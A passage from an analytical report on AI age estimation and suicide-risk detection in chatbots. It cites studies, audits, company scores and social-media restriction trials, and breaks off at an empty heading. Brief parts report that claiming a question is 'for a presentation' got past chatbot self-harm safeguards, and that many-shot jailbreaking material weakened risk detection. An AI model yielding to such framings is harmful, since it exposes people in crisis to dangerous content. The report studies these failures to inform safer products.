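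The second failure came from a change of model. In May 2026, during the study, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio, which refused all 1,848 yes-or-no questions about age. A product that relied on gpt-audio would in effect have classified children by how its own code handled refusals. The missed-minor rate is 0% if refusals count as "child" and 100% if they count as "adult". The older model refused less often, but its error rate on six-second clips was still either 14.7% or 80.1%, depending on the same choice.

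The third was inconsistency. In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model judged the same speaker to be over 18 but not over 13. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni answered that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of clips in one condition, but gave a numerical estimate above 13 for only 8.9% of them. Stewart and colleagues found a partial remedy. If a product accepted a speaker as over 13 only when the yes-or-no answer and the numerical estimate agreed, the error rate fell below 3% in 10 of the 12 combinations.

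A more capable model might contradict itself less, but it wouldn't prevent the first two failures. A company that tests an age check only once, at launch, could therefore be quoting an error rate for a system that has since changed.

Many voice products convert speech to text before the language model receives it, which makes age harder to estimate because much of the evidence of a young child's age is in the sound of the voice. Given transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged children aged 8 to 11 to be over 13 in more than half of their responses. Given the audio of the same speech, they did so in 11.6% and 2.5% of responses, respectively.

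### Inferring age from what people write

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, studied how to detect minors when a service has only the conversation to go on. They constructed 8,328 dialogues in Chinese, about half from anonymised posts by people seeking emotional help and the rest from topics in school textbooks and adult courses. The training dialogues make the speaker's stage of life explicit. In the 1,665 test dialogues, nobody states an age or a school year, so a model has to rely on details such as exam timetables, parents' rules or rent. Half of the test speakers are minors. Many of the adults are university students or people studying for professional exams, whom a careless system would easily mistake for schoolchildren.

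The baseline was direct inference: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the dialogue and judged whether the speaker was a minor. The researchers' method uses the same model with a stricter procedure. The model has to support its decision with lines the current speaker wrote, so a mother describing her son's homework or an adult remembering school shouldn't count as a minor. It also receives up to three similar cases from the training set for comparison. The researchers refined the procedure automatically, keeping a revision only if it passed a set of checks on separate dialogues.

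The procedure raised average precision, which measures how well the model's scores rank minors above adults, from 88.2% to 95.7%. It raised the F1 score, which combines the share of minors found with the share of flags that are correct, from 85.6% to 92.0%. Neither score gives the separate error rates for minors and adults, but these can be calculated from the published precision and recall and the make-up of the test set. The last column is recalculated for a service where 10% of users are minors, as in the worked example.

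| System | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Correct flags, half minors | Correct flags, 10% minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 11.8% | 17.9% | 83% | 35% |
| Full method | 9.6% | 6.2% | 94% | 62% |
| Full method without comparison cases and other context | 7.7% | 14.1% | 87% | 42% |
| Safety classifier retrained for the task | 47.2% | 6.1% | 90% | 49% |

The full method mostly benefits adults. It cuts the share of adults who are restricted by about two thirds but finds only about two more minors in every hundred. Its error rates are close to the 10% and 5% in the worked example, which suggests those rates are achievable from text alone, at least on constructed dialogues. The last column shows that a classifier looks better on a balanced test set than it would on a service with few minors. If one user in ten were a minor, 38% of the people flagged by the best system would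 be adults.

When the model finds too little evidence, the system records the speaker as "not a minor". Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't verify adulthood, and suggest that a real product could ask the user or apply a cautious default. OpenAI uses a cautious default in ChatGPT. Under the study's rule, a 15-year-old who asks two short questions about fractions and leaves would probably get the adult version. The rule keeps many adults from being treated as minors, but it also makes the missed-minor rate depend heavily on how much each person writes.

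A separate step decides whether to estimate a user's age, so that the system doesn't profile everyone who mentions school. In a test on 192 requests, that step recognised 86% of those that called for an estimate. The system would not assess minors whose conversations fall in the remaining 14%, so the 9.6% in the table understates the share of minors it misses.

People find the task hard too. Fifty untrained adults read 40 of the more difficult dialogues and were right 72.6% of the time on average, but only 54.8% of the time on the borderline ones, barely better than chance. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer, as the paper recommends, would give users someone to appeal to, but the reviewer may not be much more accurate.

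Error rates measured on the constructed dialogues could be too high or too low. The adults in them are harder to classify than a typical adult user, which probably inflates the restricted-adult rate. But each dialogue was designed to contain clues to the speaker's age, and many real conversations contain none, so classification could be less accurate in practice.

### Inferring age from behaviour

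Large platforms can estimate age from far more than one conversation. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that YouTube uses watch histories, while Instagram considers birthday posts, friends, the posts people linger on and when they log in. Meta, which owns Instagram, also analyses photos for signs of age such as height and bone structure. Months of such evidence should indicate age more accurately than a single conversation, but some of it is ambiguous, since teachers are offline during school hours just as their pupils are.

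Outsiders have little evidence for judging how accurate these systems are. ABC News gives no error rate for YouTube or Instagram. Meta has said that combining its analysis of photos, text and interactions can significantly increase the number of underage accounts it finds and removes. Removals would also rise if the system flagged more people of every age, so an increase doesn't show how often the system is wrong. Meta's settlement with the states should eventually produce better evidence, since it limits how many minors the system can miss and requires outside audits.

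Sherwood News reported a 12% missed-minor rate for ChatGPT, which is hard to interpret without knowing the share of adults restricted. Missing 12% of minors would be impressive if the system restricted 2% of adults, but worse than direct inference in the Chinese study if it restricted 30%. The figure also isn't broken down by age or length of account history. A 17-year-old with a week-old account is presumably much harder to identify than a 13-year-old who has used ChatGPT for homework all year.

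### Why laboratory accuracy overstates protection

The average missed-minor rate depends on the ages of the minors tested. At a threshold of 25, Yoti's algorithm missed 1.0% of 14-year-olds, 1.7% of 15-year-olds, 3.9% of 16-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds in NIST's tests. With equal numbers of each age, the average is 3.3%. If only 17-year-olds tried to get in, the rate would be twice as high. Older teenagers probably make up most of the minors who try to enter adult services, so a test that includes many younger children will understate the share who get through.

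Poorer photographs can also make age estimates less accurate. NIST's immigration-office photos have standard lighting and a face turned to the camera, while its border photos come from webcams and vary more. Yoti's algorithm missed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 on the office photos and 19.7% on the border photos. The miss rate for Idemia's newest entry rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%, so a large drop in accuracy isn't inevitable. A selfie taken in a bedroom is probably closer to the border photos, although an app can coach the user to hold the phone properly, which NIST's tests don't account for.

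Estimates also vary from one attempt to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily over several multi-year periods. The estimated age changed by about one to three years on average from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. If a service allows unlimited attempts, a 17-year-old close to the threshold may eventually get an estimate above it.

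In the speech study's tests with different kinds of background noise, Gemini judged children to be over 13 in only 6.1% of responses, but 67.9% of the children passed at least once in 27 checks. If the errors had been independent, about 82% would have passed at least once, so the errors were somewhat concentrated in certain children, but not enough to make retries safe. A service can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or by using the majority result of several. In the same tests, no child passed on a majority of Gemini's responses.

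Other errors don't average out across photos. The algorithms consistently overestimated Kalina's age, in many cases by around five years. A 17-year-old whose age the software overestimates in the same way would pass nearly every time, even if the service took more pictures. Services will likewise keep restricting some young-looking adults, however many selfies they take, until they produce an ID.

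The most important difference between laboratory tests and real use is that some minors try to get past the check. Some borrow an adult's face, document or account, disguise themselves, give false information about their age or location, or try again after failing. Others show the camera an image that isn't their own live face, which specialists call a presentation attack. NIST's evaluation excludes disguises, cosmetics and presentation attacks, so its missed-minor rates apply only to minors who don't try to deceive the software.

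It is harder to say how often minors try to defeat age checks. Hanaoka and colleagues illustrate how an analyst might account for this by assuming that 60% of 17-year-olds would try, but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They call this model ad hoc and suggest that analysts replace it with local evidence. Surveys of Australian children since the social media ban provide some, although a child who passed a check may have cheated or may just look old enough.

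Minors can evade age inference from text by leaving out clues to their age. Zhang and colleagues removed direct statements of age from their test dialogues, but the speakers had no reason to hide anything else. Teenagers who want to keep their Claude accounts may avoid mentioning school at all. Adults have no similar reason to mention more signs of their age, so this evasion raises the missed-minor rate and leaves the restricted-adult rate about the same.

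Circumvention also limits how much better software can help. Suppose 20% of minors get round a gate by using an adult's face or account, and the algorithm misses 7% of the others. The gate then misses about 26% of all minors. Replacing the algorithm with one that misses 2% would lower the total only to about 22%. Nearly all the minors still getting through would have used an adult's face or account, so the software would never have assessed their own faces.

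## How accurately models detect risk in conversations

The crisis classifier in the worked example found 90% of at-risk users and flagged 1% of everyone else. Those rates were hypothetical, and measured rates are scarce. Companies have published much more about how well their chatbots reply to people in distress than about how often their systems detect that distress.

The best-known figures on how often risk appears come from OpenAI. The 0.15% of weekly users in the worked example includes only those who show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In October 2025, the company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because the message estimate covers a broader range of indicators, comparing the two figures doesn't show how many such messages a suicidal user sends. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%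 of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these users also belong to the group with explicit suicidal indicators.

OpenAI can only count what its systems detect under its own definitions. If those systems miss indirect language, suicidal users will seem rarer than they are. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall (sensitivity), but it does not report the rate of false positives or missed cases.

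A false positive for self-harm risk is unlikely to lead to a police visit. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote that they knew of no AI company that made such referrals.

### Noticing risk and replying well

A chatbot can detect that someone is suicidal and still reply badly. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a language model and human clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The model detected safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, so a test of detection alone would have ranked it higher, but it explored those concerns less than half as often. In most runs, the patient disclosed passive suicidal ideation, meaning a wish to be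 dead without an intention to act, and the model changed the subject.

Companies also disagree about what a good reply is. Saltz and Leibowicz found in February 2026 that Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT might also offer a grounding exercise, such as naming five things the user can see. They argue that ending a conversation with a helpline number is not necessarily adequate support. Two products could therefore detect risk in the same message equally well but respond to the user very differently.

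*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tests VERA-MH, a scoring guide that rates detection and response separately. The first of its five dimensions is whether the chatbot detects potential risk. The other four are whether it asks a direct question to confirm the risk, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of an AI. The guide rates missing a sign of risk as "high potential for harm", but a false alarm as only suboptimal.

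Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. Automated scoring therefore seems workable, at least for conversations like these. But no conversation ran longer than 20 turns, and the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

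### Detection gets worse in long conversations

People often confide in a chatbot after a long exchange about something else. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preceding conversation makes suicidal statements harder for models to recognise. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before running it.

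The researchers took 400 clinician-validated statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them at depths of 0 to 200 speaker turns in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal ideation was present.

The study scored them by F1, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for detecting minors:

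F1 = (2 × predictive value × sensitivity) ÷ (predictive value + sensitivity)

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of suicidal statements that are flagged. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. A score of 0.86 could mean that both are 86%, or that every flag is correct but a quarter of the suicidal statements are missed.

Like predictive value, F1 falls when the condition is rare. A reader with 86% sensitivity and a 14% false alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.86 if half the statements were suicidal, but only about 0.02 if 0.15% were. F1 scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing readers of the same material.

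The models' F1 fell as conversations got longer in every model family. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns because they had started higher. The decline is a good reason not to rely on tests that use only short prompts, though it gives little support for replacing these models with human readers.

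The researchers then tested 12 of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length. The largest drop followed adversarial material, such as many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples shows an assistant complying with requests it should refuse.

Restating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 after therapy transcripts, recovering 89% of the loss, and by 0.08 after the jailbreaking material, recovering only 38%. These figures imply original losses of very roughly 0.13 and 0.21. The near-complete recovery after therapy transcripts suggests that the models could still recognise suicidal language but had partly lost track of the task.

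This finding favours a separate classifier that receives fresh instructions each time it runs, because the model that writes the replies may be following instructions it received hundreds of turns earlier. The study tested whether models could recognise a single statement, so it is weaker evidence about risk that becomes apparent only across several statements. It also didn't measure how the models would have replied.

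### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations*, in which clinicians read 600 random conversations, also includes a much larger audit of Ash, a live chatbot for mental health support. Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, employs four of the study's six authors. Ash has two layers of protection. Its conversational model can recognise risk and give crisis resources in its reply, and an independent classifier reads the user's text and can trigger a banner.

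*Beyond Simulations* randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model acting as a judge read each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Conversations flagged by the judge but not by Ash's classifier went to clinicians.

| Stage | September | December | Total |
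|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In 3 of 800 conversations flagged by the judge, clinicians confirmed risk and neither layer provided crisis resources, giving a reported miss rate of 0.38% for the whole system. This isn't the share of at-risk users whom Ash failed, because clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800 conversations.

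The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the judge. A judge that raised more false alarms would flag more conversations and lower Ash's failure rate, without any user getting more help. The researchers tightened the judge's threshold in December because the September threshold produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep reviewing. If the stricter threshold had applied in both months, the judge would have flagged 482 conversations, including all three failures, and the rate would have been 0.62%.

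If the judge missed more conversations involving risk, any failures in them would go unnoticed, because clinicians in this part of the audit saw only conversations the judge had flagged. To check for this, clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed the random sample of 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, and Ash had given crisis resources in each of the six.

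That is reassuring, but with only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%, the lower end of the study's 95% confidence interval. By the same calculation, Ash could fail to provide resources in up to 46% of at-risk conversations and still have a perfect record in this sample. The earlier 0.5% upper limit is much lower only because it is a share of all conversations, including the 99% with no sign of risk.

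The audit's most useful finding may be that the conversational model usually gave crisis resources when Ash's classifier missed the risk. It did so in 77 of the 80 missed conversations in which clinicians confirmed risk. Even if all 456 conversations that the classifier caught were genuine, it missed 15% of the at-risk conversations that the judge found, so a company that relied on the classifier alone would have failed many more users.

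The three failures also show that counting helplines is a crude way to assess replies. A reply that gave a helpline number would pass even if the user ignored the number. All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In the first, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In the second, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

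These results may not carry over to general chatbots. People who open a mental health app expect to talk about their feelings, and those who agree to share their conversations may be unusually trusting or open.

### Remembering risk between conversations

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss signs of danger spread across several. Someone might describe feeling hopeless on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medication on Thursday. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can consult them later.

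According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and the company keeps them for a limited time. With this context, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative.

OpenAI reported gains on internal tests of difficult cases. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance in giving safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the wider set of updates improved performance by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

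These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting scores. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it could mean a rise from 40% to 90%. The company also did not say how long it keeps the notes, how many users have one, or how often the system fails to write a note when it should.

OpenAI did assess the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect a conversation that contains no sign of risk. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, but that doesn't show how people fare when a note about them is wrong.

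Safety summaries also combine features of both kinds of protection. They are based on what someone wrote, as with any conversation-level classifier, but the judgement also applies to that person's later conversations. A summary is much less restrictive than a teen account and it expires, but a mistake can still affect the person after the original conversation ends.

### What the companies' own scores measure

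Most scores AI companies publish measure how their models reply. In December 2025, Anthropic reported how often Claude responded appropriately in three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude normally receives on Claude.ai.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
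| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations that older models had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

These models are now old, but the comparison between tests is still useful. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages, but 30 points apart in longer conversations. The third test was deliberately difficult. Claude had to take over conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and treat the earlier replies as its own. An earlier model had handled some of these conversations badly.

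Anthropic's scores don't show how often the classifier behind Claude's crisis banner detects risk. A model could reply appropriately to nearly every crisis while the classifier missed many of them, or the reverse.

OpenAI's scores from the same period have a similar limitation. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77%. The score on a related benchmark for self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933, according to OpenAI. For that benchmark, OpenAI's automated graders mainly checked whether the reply avoided content the company prohibits, so a reply that simply changed the subject might pass.

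Experts don't fully agree on the right reply. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore measures agreement with one company's written policy, which some clinicians would probably dispute. Counting refusals doesn't solve the problem. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal disclosures, cautions that a reply can contain both wording typical of a refusal and meaningful support.

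Newer models have not improved steadily. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely fixed them, but companies that build products on the same models write their own prompts, so their users wouldn't automatically benefit. The following month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in longer conversations on harmful topics, but that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable.

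OpenAI reports clearer progress with GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. The model replies more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from testers trying to provoke failures, without refusing harmless requests more often. OpenAI says the improvement extends to severe cases in which the danger emerges from context, and short tests are least informative about these cases. But a comparison with an older model doesn't show how often people in crisis still get a poor reply.

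### Fiction, research and indirect distress

The hardest messages to classify are those that could come from either a suicidal person or someone who isn't suicidal. Anthropic's single-message tests include some of these, such as fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress. In its December 2025 results, Anthropic reported scores for clearly dangerous requests and for harmless ones, and the models refused fewer than 0.1% of the harmless requests. It reported no score for the ambiguous messages, so the near-perfect results cover only the easier cases.

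The classifier behind Claude's banner avoids part of this problem by responding to fiction as well as to personal distress. The model writing the reply still has to decide whether to help with the scene, ask about the writer or withhold a detail, and each choice could be wrong.

Questions asked for research raise the same difficulty, because people at risk can claim to be researchers. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who describes being actively suicidal and getting past a chatbot's safeguards by saying the question was for research. *Beyond Simulations* tested a mild version of this tactic by following up requests about self-harm and suicide with "This is for a presentation". The share of harmful replies rose from 12.7% to 58.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and from 0.4% to 10.0% for Ash, but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. All the models ran without the safeguards of a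 finished product.

Refusing every such question isn't a good solution. The same study used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk. The three GPT-5 models answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Answering so few directly may be sensible in a therapy app, where someone might ask a factual question to raise something personal. On a general chatbot, it would mostly frustrate students and journalists.

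Models are more likely to miss distress when people express it indirectly. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that suicidal people may write about feeling like a burden or cut off from others without mentioning death. Many people who aren't suicidal write the same things. Risk also ranges from passive thoughts to planning and attempts, and it can rise or fall within one conversation. A yes-or-no classifier needs a cutoff somewhere in that range. Chatbots also usually lack access to a user's history of suicide attempts or self-harm, which is the strongest predictor of suicide.

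One Ash user devised a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. Recognising the code required earlier context, whereas in the study by Kalinich and colleagues a long context made detection worse. A classifier that reads each message separately is less likely to lose track of its task, but it can't decode a message whose meaning depends on something the user explained earlier. This is a strong reason to use both a separate classifier and a well-trained conversational model.

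### Classifiers for young people

Some conversations are riskier for a 14-year-old than for an adult. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for these cases and compares it with general-purpose ones. Eleven teenagers and four young adults donated 344 real chatbot conversations, which the researchers divided into 3,999 short exchanges. They added 8,450 synthetic exchanges to cover rarer risks. The risk categories include self-harm, sexual content, manipulation, bad advice and harm to social development.

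The classifiers were then tested on 2,921 exchanges, 63% of them risky. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores and the make-up of the test set.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 1% | 91% | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 1% | 92% | 0.15 |
| Perspective API | 23% | 17% | 70% | 0.35 |
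| WildGuard | 44% | 10% | 89% | 0.59 |
| Aegis | 66% | 23% | 84% | 0.74 |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 21% | 88% | 0.88 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general classifiers. OpenAI's tool is designed to detect overt problems such as hate and violence, so it was unlikely to flag a chatbot for giving a teenager dubious relationship advice. But even in the category that covers self-harm, grooming and mental health, OpenAI's tool, Perspective API and Llama Guard 3 each missed more than 84% of the risky exchanges, compared with 25% for Aegis and 12% for YouthSafe.

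YouthSafe's false alarm rate is a more serious problem than its F1 score suggests. Only 23% of the exchanges in the donated conversations were risky, and at that rate about 56% of its flags would be correct. These conversations averaged about 12 exchanges, and if errors were independent, more than 90% of harmless conversations of that length would trigger at least one false alarm. The real share is probably lower, because errors cluster and many of the safe exchanges in the test came from synthetic dialogues designed to show a risk. Even so, a classifier with these error rates would be better for making replies more careful than for alerting parents.

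The model's mistakes tended to involve ambiguous exchanges. It flagged a role-play with a killer from a film as violent, although the teenager was plainly playing along. It missed an exchange in which a young person mentioned being bullied and the chatbot's character responded coolly. Yu and colleagues evaluated each exchange on its own, and the earlier conversation might have helped in both cases.

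The second example also shows that YouthSafe gives one verdict on both sides of an exchange, so "unsafe" might mean that the teenager is in distress, that the chatbot behaved badly, or both. That is enough to decide whether a conversation needs attention, but a company would need more information to know whether to offer the teenager help or fix the chatbot.

A youth classifier also depends on identifying which users are young. Yu and colleagues oppose a single standard for all ages and warn that a model tuned for young people could be too sensitive for adults. A service that followed their advice would need an age gate to decide whose conversations to check. With the gate from the worked example, which misses 10% of minors, YouthSafe's 89% sensitivity would fall to about 80% across all minors, if the minors the gate missed had as many risky exchanges on average as the others.

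## Randomised trials of removing access and of offering help

Identifying vulnerable users helps them only if the intervention that follows works. A restricted account might be no better for a teenager than an ordinary one, and a suicidal adult might ignore the helpline that a classifier displays. Randomised trials can test whether such interventions help. Chance decides who gets the intervention, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the intervention and not to the kind of people who chose it.

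Most trials of restricting access are about social media. They test complete removal or a tight time limit, so they are closer to Claude's ban on minors than to ChatGPT's teen version.

### Paying adults to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest trials took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied adults who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off that platform for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off only the first week, so the trials measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

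Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
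| Where the median user would move | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Size relative to an average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all apps | 9 minutes | No clear change |

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is also less certain, because it did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance once they adjusted for the study's many other outcomes.

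Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram had a larger improvement, of 0.111 standard deviations, enough to move the median user to about the 54th percentile. This result is the most relevant to teenage girls, but no participants were under 18, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Seven earlier trials of at least a week's abstention had found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. The highest estimate, 0.47, came from a one-week trial with 140 people. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.47 or larger, so small trials that report a significant benefit tend to exaggerate it. The two large trials are probably the better guide for adults.

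In the app data, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The trials therefore measured the effect of replacing one platform with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other things. Closing a teenager's chatbot account would probably cause a similar swap, and the result would depend on which chatbot the teenager tried next.

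The participants were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study and all of them were willing to leave the service for $25 a week. A gate applies mainly to people who have not volunteered. They might benefit more from losing access if they include heavy users who cannot stop, or less if they depend on the service for friendship.

### What changes when a rule covers everyone

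Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that we can learn little from trials of individuals about the effect of mass adoption, or of policies that restrict a whole age group, because the effect of quitting depends on whether others quit too. A teenager who is the only one to quit Instagram may miss the group chat where friends plan the weekend, but if the whole class quits, they have to plan somewhere else.

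The trials have limits besides scale. Most ask people to quit after years of use, whereas a minimum age would also stop younger children from joining. Someone who has learned to compare herself constantly with influencers may keep doing so for weeks after quitting, while a child who never joined might not pick up the habit. Trials also tend to last a few weeks, and the benefits could grow with longer abstention or fade as people get used to it.

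A collective rule may do more good than individual quitting. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) concludes that many people use social media because others do, and would be better off if everyone used it less. Felton adds that heavy use can affect even teenagers who abstain, for example when friends show them posts or when a friend's distress spreads to them. He concludes only that small effects in individual trials don't rule out the possibility that social media caused most of the decline in teenage mental health.

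A collective rule could also do less good than these arguments imply. Unlike someone who quits alone, a group that loses access can move together to an app with fewer protections.

For chatbots, the gap between individual and collective effects may be smaller. A teenager can talk to a companion character whether or not any classmates do, so quitting alone should carry less of a social penalty. Individual trials might therefore be more informative about chatbots than about social media. But classmates can recommend a chatbot or lend an account, and Felton includes widespread access to generative AI among the subjects that trials of whole groups could help study.

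### Limiting teenagers' social media in Britain

The British government commissioned a pilot with teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2026, but families joined the group they felt most comfortable with instead of being randomised. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 309 families before and after a month of restrictions. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked social media from 9pm to 7am, and a third removed the apps. A further 78 families changed nothing.

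Many participants reported better sleep, concentration and family life. Some also felt cut off from friends, particularly those who had lost Snapchat. They were usually the only ones in their circle whose access was restricted, so Savanta warns that their isolation may not reflect what would happen under a universal rule.

The pilot is more useful as evidence about whether families can keep to restrictions. By their own accounts, 43% followed the 15-minute limit completely, compared with 65% for the curfew and 70% for removing the apps. Restrictions were commonly broken by using old phones or laptops, or because parents gave in. These families had chosen their restriction and were paid to take part, so compliance with an imposed rule might well be lower.

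In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, called the pilot a feasibility study and objected that it had no control group. The 78 unrestricted families provide only a weak comparison, since they chose to change nothing and may already have differed from the others. Woodward also pointed out that the government then announced a different curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds, from midnight to 6am, which they can switch off.

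A trial in Bradford should provide much stronger evidence. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public trial register, the researchers aim to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools. They will randomise whole year groups, so most of a pupil's school friends should face the same rule. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in the restricted year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9pm to 7am. For the other pupils, the same app will only record their use.

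The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils report by questionnaire. The research team is especially interested in pupils who already have symptoms, according to its own page, Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*. That group matters most for protecting vulnerable users, because a small average effect could hide a large benefit for a few. Enrolment runs from September 2026 to March 2027, and there are no results yet.

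Randomising groups makes a trial less precise than randomising individuals, because pupils in the same year resemble each other. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between groups. With 36 groups of 125 and an *r* of 0.02, the 4,500 pupils provide about as much information as 1,300 randomised individually. Such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, and measuring anxiety at the start would let it detect somewhat smaller effects. A null result would therefore be evidence against a large benefit, but not against one as small as the adult Instagram effect.

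A smaller trial, PeerScreen, randomises groups of friends instead of school years. Its protocol, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, calls for 80 groups of two to six friends aged 13 to 24. For four weeks, the intervention groups will limit smartphones to an hour a day and other screens to 14 hours a week, and the rest will be controls. Friends who cut back together should lose less contact with each other, though their other classmates will use screens as before.

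### Koko's trial of detection followed by help

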